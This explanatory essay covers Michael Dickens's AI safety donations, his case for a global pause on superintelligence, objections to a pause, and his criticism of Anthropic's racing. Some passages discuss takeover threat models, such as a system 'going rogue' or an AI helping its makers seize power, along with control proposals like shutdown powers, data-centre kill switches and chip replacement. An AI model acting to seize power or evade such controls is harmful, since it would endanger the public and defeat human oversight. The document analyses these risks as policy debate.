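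Dickens looked for groups that tried to persuade policymakers, put extinction risk ahead of lesser harms, worked on US policy and needed money. Only PauseAI US, the Center for AI Policy and Palisade met all four conditions. Even so, a group that tested messages came first because its work was cheap and could make everyone else's advocacy more effective.

| Rank | Organization | Main work | Dickens's reason for the rank |
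|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Safety and Governance Fund | Testing which messages about AI risk persuade people | Inexpensive, and useful to other campaigners |
| 2 | PauseAI US | Protests, letter-writing and lobbying | Large funders avoid protests |
| 3 | Center for AI Policy | Lobbying and drafting legislation | Experienced staff and concrete proposals |
| 4 | Palisade Research | Demonstrating dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers | Much like the third, but easier to fund |
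| 5 | MIRI | Public communication and policy research | Trusted leaders, but a less targeted audience |

Dickens gave a lot of weight to concrete proposals. The Center for AI Policy had drafted a bill that would require buyers of $30,000 AI chips to fill in a one-page form, require permits for the most advanced AI systems, and let the government shut down a system that was going rogue. By contrast, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had recommended that regulators should have enough expertise, which nobody disputes. Dickens put the think tank in the lowest group, along with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future Society, the Horizon Institute and Stop AI.

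This method favours groups that work in public. The Horizon Institute places people in government and think tanks, and Dickens judged it largely by six pieces of work by its fellows. He rated three as perhaps slightly useful, one as irrelevant and two as probably harmful. He reasoned that a group with poor public reports probably does poor work in private too. That is plausible, but an outsider could not tell such a group from one that says little publicly but talks to legislators a great deal.

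Dickens valued policy work highly enough to favor it in closer cases too. One was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a discussion site that influences much AI safety work. Dickens imagined ten kinds of safety work, each worth one point on average, and supposed that Lightcone made all of them 20% better. That would be worth two points, while well-directed policy work would be worth five. He invented the numbers for illustration, and Lightcone would be the better choice if policy work were worth less than two points.

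As a rule of thumb, Dickens now did not want to give to any group that Open Philanthropy had funded. They were 80% confident that the grantmaker had bad judgement on AI policy, because it preferred groups that looked respectable and played down extinction, and would not fund groups that opposed AI companies. In the comments, an Open Philanthropy grant investigator said it had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, Dickens's fourth choice. Elsewhere in the discussion, Dickens said they treated Open Philanthropy's funding as only weak to moderate evidence against a group. That position is easier to defend than a strict rule, which would have excluded Palisade.

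### Protests, letters and the 2025 report

Dickens had little evidence that protests work when they first gave to PauseAI. They suspected that people protest mainly for enjoyment, and distrusted sociology because so many of its findings fail to replicate. In April 2025 they reviewed the five strongest studies of protest outcomes and found the evidence better than expected. By November they were fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help.

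The good studies looked at nationwide protests, which may affect politicians partly by showing how many voters care. Small demonstrations outside AI companies can't show that in the same way. In a post on Philosophical Multicore that November, Dickens called the evidence on small protests weak but suspected that they help too. PauseAI's protests had produced no large visible effect in the year since Dickens's first gifts. Dickens had expected this but still counted it as slight evidence against the protests' effectiveness.

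Another review that month covered disruptive and violent protests, for which the evidence was mixed. It was relevant to Stop AI, which has blocked traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. Dickens had declined to fund the group in 2024 because its tactics could backfire and its founders kept changing their reasons for using them. The review gave Dickens no reason to change their mind, although it did not show that disruption fails.

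Letter-writing campaigns gave Dickens a second reason to support PauseAI US. In May 2025 the group organized a campaign asking members of Congress not to impose a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and it later ran one in support of the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Dickens analyzed the cost-effectiveness of such campaigns and concluded that they were valuable. Dickens thought they might be the most important thing the group did, and knew of no other group running them.

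In September 2025 Dickens published *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, a report for the research organization Rethink Priorities. It recommended talking to policymakers about extinction risk, writing legislation to reduce it, persuading developers to train language models to be more considerate of animals, and planning for animal welfare after AI transforms the world.

Protests were not among the four. Dickens preferred lobbying in theory, but it was less neglected than protest, and it was hard to tell which lobbyists were effective. Dickens therefore chose PauseAI US, a group they could understand. It also employed a lobbyist who spoke plainly about extinction, though he had less experience than some lobbyists at other groups.

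### Is AI for animals a better buy?

Dickens at first refused to cover animals in the report for Rethink Priorities because misalignment seemed a bigger problem, but a short argument changed their mind. If an AI aligned with human wishes has an 80% chance of being good for animals, it has a 20% chance of being bad for them. Efforts to prevent the bad outcome receive much less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If an extra dollar does less good the more money a cause already has, a dollar spent on animals may do more good than one spent on AI safety.

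Whether 20% is the right threshold depends on how likely misalignment is. Let *p* be the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, and assume that the two outcomes are equally bad and equally preventable. An aligned AI that is bad for animals then has a probability of 0.2 × (1 − *p*). If the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk divided by the money already spent on it, work for animals is the better buy when:

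animal funding ÷ AI safety funding < 0.2 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Dickens puts their P(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at roughly 50%. If misalignment accounts for all of that, the threshold is 20%. The threshold rises to 60% if *p* is 25% and falls to about 1% if *p* is 95%, which is close to the view Dickens attributes to MIRI.

The argument is strong against AI safety as a whole, which is mostly technical research, but weaker against the pause advocacy Dickens funds, because that advocacy receives only a small part of AI safety money and may be even more neglected than work for animals. Dickens gave this as a reason to keep funding it. They added that a pause would leave more time for work on animals, but that depends on getting one, which Dickens thinks is unlikely.

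The assumption of equal preventability is also doubtful. Training a language model to speak more kindly about animals may have no effect on a much more powerful system later. The 20% figure was only a supposition, and it should be lower if Dickens was right in 2026 that a superintelligence bad for animals would probably be bad for humans too. The argument gives some donors good reason to fund this work, but it does not show that Dickens should have moved money to it.

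### What Dickens planned and what they gave

Dickens agrees with the usual advice that small donors should give everything to their first choice, but in 2024 they split the money. They did not want to supply too much of the AI Safety and Governance Fund's small budget, and they had given $5,000 to PauseAI Global, which supports volunteers in many countries, before finishing the review. They planned to give most of the rest to PauseAI US.

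Some of these gifts appear in Dickens's account on Manifund, a website where charities post funding proposals.

| Recipient | Planned in 2024 | Recorded on Manifund |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| PauseAI Global (volunteer stipends) | $5,000 | $5,451 |
| AI Safety and Governance Fund | $5,000 | $5,050 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | none | $200 |
| Total | $40,000 | $15,701 |

The four smallest gifts add up to $701, which matches two early deposits. That money probably came from EA Community Choice, a Manifund programme that gave users money to donate, so Dickens's own gifts through Manifund may total $15,000.

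The large gap between Dickens's plan and Manifund's records is the other $25,000 for PauseAI US. Manifund lists only what passes through its own accounts, and Dickens's donor-advised fund can pay a charity directly. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) describes PauseAI US as the main recipient of the previous year's donations and reports a $10,000 gift to the AI Safety and Governance Fund, twice the planned amount. If both statements are right, PauseAI US received more than $10,000, and at least $5,000 of that went outside Manifund, as did nearly half the gift to the Fund. Dickens's later account only partly supports the planned $30,000 for PauseAI US.

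For 2025, Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, noting that the group was small and had no support from grantmakers. They also considered gifts that are not tax-deductible, which their donor-advised fund cannot make. Their tentative favourite was ControlAI, which campaigns for a pause in Britain and the United States, and they were weighing the congressional campaigns of Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws. Manifund's last entry for Dickens dates from around the start of 2025, too early to show whether they followed this plan. By the time of their 2026 donation post, published on Philosophical Multicore that November, Dickens no longer wanted to spend 200 hours on the decision.

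The case for small donations has weakened for some of the groups on Dickens's list. In early 2026, MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reported a gift of $2.9 million, which completed its fundraising goal, and another of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder. A gift of $40,000 now matters much less to MIRI. Protest groups seem to be in a different position. Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are still very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded such a group, and the organizations covered wrote most of their own descriptions, so this is partly an appeal from people who want the money, but it fits what Dickens found in 2024 and 2025.

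Dickens's reviews have also influenced other people's donations. One reader commented under the 2025 post that Dickens's writing had inspired much of their giving. The reader had donated almost $30,000 over the previous year, with 70%, or about $21,000, going to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade. The $21,000 is roughly half of what Dickens planned to give in a year. The reader was not sure where the money would have gone otherwise.

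## Why does Dickens want an AI pause, and why do they distrust Anthropic?

Dickens wants their donations to make a global ban on developing superintelligence more likely, with the ban lasting until someone proves that superintelligence is safe. Their 2024 and 2025 donation posts contain most of the argument, which they extended and partly revised in several 2026 essays.

### The argument for stopping

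Dickens starts from the claim that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. They say they have no expertise in AI, but note that experts cannot agree on which alignment research is promising. They are 70% confident that the field needs fundamentally new ideas.

Dickens argues that nobody can write a rule that lets companies build superintelligence and also prevents extinction, because nobody knows which safeguards work. They would prefer such a rule to a ban if anyone could write it. Without one, they think companies should not build superintelligence until someone learns how to stop it from killing everyone. The ban would have to be global because a misaligned AI is dangerous wherever someone builds it.

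This argument works against rules meant to guarantee safety, but it is weaker against rules that only reduce the risk, because inspections or mandatory tests could prevent some disasters even if nobody knows how to prevent them all. Dickens partly accepts this. They count work on ordinary safety regulation among the best things anyone can do, and expect a treaty to be easier once the United States, China and the European Union each have rules. But they want those rules soon, even if they are crude. If waiting for better drafting raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, Dickens would not wait, because they think rules that stifle the economy are less than 1% as bad as extinction.

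In the 2025 post that put their P(doom) at roughly 50%, Dickens wrote that there is no good plan. They did not expect a pause, and they did not think moderate regulation or alignment research would prevent extinction. If humanity survives, they think it will be through luck. Today's alignment methods might turn out to be good enough, superintelligence might be decades away, a smaller disaster might frighten world leaders into acting, or Dickens might have misunderstood the problem. They thought each of these was unlikely, but that together they gave humanity decent odds of survival.

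Dickens called a pause the least bad plan but admitted they had no strong argument for ranking it first. They based the ranking mostly on their belief that the other plans are worse than people think. They also said nobody had explained well why someone with a P(doom) below 95% should favour a pause, and left that question for later.

Dickens had become more confident in a pause since 2024, largely because of what they call non-alignment problems. These are grave problems that advanced AI could cause even if researchers solved alignment, including misuse, harm to animals, mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and a gradual loss of human control over society. Dickens doubts that research alone will solve these problems and weakly believes that a pause is the best way to handle them. Extra time would clearly help with open questions such as whether AI systems can suffer. It would do less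 to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, since that depends on who controls the technology when the pause ends.

### Objections to a pause

Dickens considers competition with China the strongest objection to a pause, but is 90% confident that it fails. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dickens had argued against this view in 2024, saying that treaties restrained the nuclear arms race fairly well, that China was behind, and that its government seemed less interested in racing and more worried about AI than the US government.

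They also argued that it rarely matters who builds superintelligence first, because everyone dies if alignment is hard, and a fully aligned AI would refuse an order to take over the world. The second claim assumes that an aligned AI follows ethics rather than its makers' wishes, but an AI that simply pursued its makers' aims would help them take over. Dickens takes that danger seriously in the later *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026), writing that people will keep their freedoms after superintelligence only if whoever controls it allows them to. This implies that it matters a great deal who builds it first.

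The reply about treaties does not have this problem, because nobody can win the race if everyone stops. It does depend on each side being able to check that the other has stopped. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg 2026) describes a way to do this, proposed by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, and governments would gradually replace most or all of the existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The group concluded that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause once they could trust others to do the same. That makes the technical objection much weaker, but Bessent's remark suggests that the American government does not yet have this preference.

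Another objection is that a pause would create a hardware overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that could make AI leap forward when the pause ends. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made this argument. Dickens thinks Altman is being disingenuous, because Altman also wants to fund more chip production, which would make the overhang larger. Dickens also argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, and cites a report by the research group AI Impacts that found no case in another industry that matched the predicted leap. Altman's motives have no bearing on whether the argument is right. The point about demand is better, but companies would still buy chips to run the models they already have. The working group's plan deals with the problem more directly, because chips that piled up during the pause would be of little use for training.

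Dickens is 95% confident that enforcing a pause would not require an authoritarian state, which some critics fear it would. Dickens says that controls on AI chips as strict as those on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be made into methamphetamine, would be enough to slow and monitor hardware development. Even collecting chips from individuals would not require such a state, in their view, because Australia made its citizens hand over guns and remained a fairly free society. These comparisons suit chip manufacturing, which a few companies dominate, better than the measures Dickens discussed in 2026, which include monitoring chips in use and something like a remote kill switch for every data centre. Those measures would mainly affect large companies rather than private citizens, but they go well beyond the rules for cold medicine.

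A pause would also delay any benefits from AI. Dickens replies that rushing makes sense only for someone whose P(doom) is below roughly 0.1% or who cares very little about future generations, because extinction would harm all of those generations, while getting AI sooner would benefit only people alive now.

The case for a pause may hold even if only people alive today count. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. A ten-year pause would then lead to the deaths of about 7% of people now alive. If the risk of extinction without a pause is 50%, the pause still saves more of them on average if it lowers the risk to about 46%. This is part of the argument that Dickens found missing for people with a P(doom) well below 95%. But a pause that left the risk unchanged would lead to those deaths without saving anyone.

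A related worry is that a pause might never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026), the LessWrong user wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Dickens agrees that regulations might be hard to lift, but thinks they are unlikely to last a thousand years or so. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you can never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as wolajacy believes, later generations will have strong reasons to return to it, and cheaper chips will make that easier even without another surge of investment.

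Dickens concedes that a pause is politically unrealistic, and replies only that it is less unrealistic than most people assume. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful systems. Dickens would have thought it unlikely to attract as much attention as it did. Events in 2026 gave their view some further support. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. But the Trump administration still largely resisted binding rules.

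### When to pause, and for how long

Some people who accept most of this would rather pause later, once AI is good enough to help with safety research. Dickens argues against them in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, from July 2026. Whenever a company considers stopping, it weighs the chance that continuing will kill everyone against the certain loss of most of its potential profit, and a rival may kill everyone even if it stops. Dickens does not believe that anyone under that pressure could judge the risk rationally. They also expect AI that can do human work more cheaply to greatly change the economy and society, so governments would have to negotiate a late pause during that upheaval.

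Even an early pause might fail. In September 2026, Dickens argued on Philosophical Multicore that people would probably end a pause too soon and everyone would die. Until a few months earlier, they had used a simplified mental model in which disaster came from developers racing ahead. They now thought stopping the race would probably only postpone the disaster.

This problem follows from the original argument. If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, nobody can be sure they would recognize a solution. Yet governments would have to recognize one to end a pause at the right time, while under pressure from companies, voters and rivals who want the benefits.

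The new conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Dickens's P(doom) of about 50% from the year before, which already assumed that a pause probably would not happen. If extinction is more likely than not even after a pause, then pausing looks no safer than the future Dickens was already predicting. The two are consistent if Dickens's P(doom) has risen, or if "likely" means only that an early end is the most probable of several outcomes. Either way, supporters of a pause need to plan for its end as well as its beginning. Removing the training chips would help, because a government that changed its mind would have to wait for manufacturers to make new ones.

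### A fallback plan

Dickens still favoured a pause in the August essay on civil liberties, and described the rest of the essay as contingency planning. It addresses a danger behind many non-alignment problems, which is that superintelligence could give its owner an extraordinary advantage over other powerful people. Today the most powerful person in the world has no such advantage over the tenth most powerful. Dickens expects superintelligence to end liberal democracy by default.

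One response is to give everyone their own AI, but whoever builds the first superintelligence might keep it. Dickens sketches a gradual version meant to avoid this. Everyone receives an AI assistant that is clever but well short of superintelligent. Developers then make a new model that is only slightly better, so that it could not defeat all the existing ones combined, and give that to everyone too. They repeat this for each generation. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

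Dickens gives this approach perhaps a 1–10% chance of getting round a developer that refuses to share. They doubt it helps at all if attacking with AI is easier than defending, since one malicious owner could then do catastrophic damage. It would not protect animals, because factory-farmed chickens won't have their own AI assistants. Many superintelligences with different goals might also fight one another or make threats of torture, which could cause enormous suffering.

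The plan is also weak as a fallback. Each step must be small, so countries would still need a binding agreement that limits how fast AI improves, along with monitoring and a way to shut down anyone who breaks it. A world that failed to agree on a pause would probably fail to agree on this too. Dickens makes much the same point, and concludes that the plan is riskier than a pause and doesn't seem any easier.

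*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) offers a fallback that would still work if diplomacy failed. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

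### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's founders worried about extinction from AI and still entered the race to build it. Dickens sees this as part of a pattern in which the companies that did most to speed up AI all acted in the name of safety. People at Anthropic have told Dickens that a safety-minded company needs leading models to learn how to align them. Dickens calls this argument disingenuous, or at least motivated reasoning, because Anthropic has pushed beyond its rivals' models instead of just matching them. Dickens also accuses the company of "almost-but-not-technically lying" about whether it would advance AI capabilities.

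Dickens proposed several alternatives in 2024. They were 90% confident that Anthropic could learn nearly as much from models three quarters as good as the best, and equally confident that many promising kinds of alignment research do not need the best models. They were 98% confident that safety research on other companies' leading models would serve Anthropic's stated purpose, though they admitted that rivals might refuse to cooperate. They were only 60% confident that a company working with the most advanced models learns as much about making AI more capable as about making it safe.

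If a company really needed advanced models for safety research, Dickens wrote, it would do the following:

1. Stop developing AI for a time.
2. Learn everything it can about alignment from its current model.
3. Publish a report on how it would use a more capable AI to improve alignment.
4. Ask outside alignment researchers to review the report.
5. Resume only if the reviewers strongly agree that it is reasonable.

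The last step is demanding because, as Dickens had already noted, alignment experts disagree about the basic approach, so a company that waited for a strong consensus might wait indefinitely. Dickens might welcome that, but it makes the procedure closer to a ban than to a set of conditions a company could expect to meet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved partway towards slowing down. In September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. A sequel on 30 November proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the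 same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

In the sequel, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in a passage that Lifland quotes. Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The main difference from Dickens's procedure is that Amodei would let Anthropic continue and decide for itself when to stop, whereas Dickens wants a company to stop until outsiders agree that it is safe to continue.

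Anthropic also made its own commitment to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Even if each wait delayed the next model by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. Anthropic described the measure as a small first step and an experiment. The commitment is much weaker than what Dickens asked for, because it requires no outside approval and lets the company continue capabilities research with older models.

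Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing only for himself, treats slowing down as more than a side issue. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he lists the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk.

### Influence from within

Two years after warning Dickens against campaigns that might antagonize AI companies, Scott Alexander developed the case for working with those companies in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He agrees that a global pause offers the best chance of survival. In case a pause fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to have as long a lead as possible. They could then stop just short of superintelligence and use that lead to do safety research with the help of very advanced AI. He objects to people who want such companies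 to stop now, whatever their rivals do, and who have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

This gives Anthropic a better reason to build leading models than the one Dickens attacked in 2024. A company with models three quarters as good as the best could still do useful research, but it would have no lead to give up. The natural reply, which appears in Dickens's July essay, is that a company close to superintelligence will always find a reason to keep going. The plan requires a company to give up its lead when that lead is most valuable, and Alexander himself calls it dangerous.

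*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends an option between the two. One company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start training again if nobody followed. This avoids Alexander's main objection, because the company would not leave the race for good. But Irving acknowledges that companies would find it hard to commit to such conditions, since evidence of whether rivals were responding would be ambiguous.

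Dickens's distrust extends beyond Anthropic. In 2025 they wrote that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse, and that groups often appeared to prioritize extinction risk but then did something unrelated or harmful. Dickens distinguishes this from harm that nobody could have foreseen. They still trust MIRI, for example, even though its early warnings seem to have helped inspire Altman to start OpenAI. They now avoid giving to any group that is vague about extinction or seems to believe superintelligence will be safe only if that group builds it.

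Dickens explained this in a short LessWrong post, and the discussion was partly about whether Anthropic could have coordinated with its rivals instead of racing them. Estimates of Anthropic's chance of success ranged from 1–2% to 10%. If coordination would have cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 40%, a 10% chance of success would have lowered the expected risk by one percentage point, which would justify a heavy economic cost by Dickens's 2024 standard. A 1% chance would have lowered it by a tenth of a point, and Anthropic could more plausibly claim that its safety work and influence on other companies reduce the risk by more than that.
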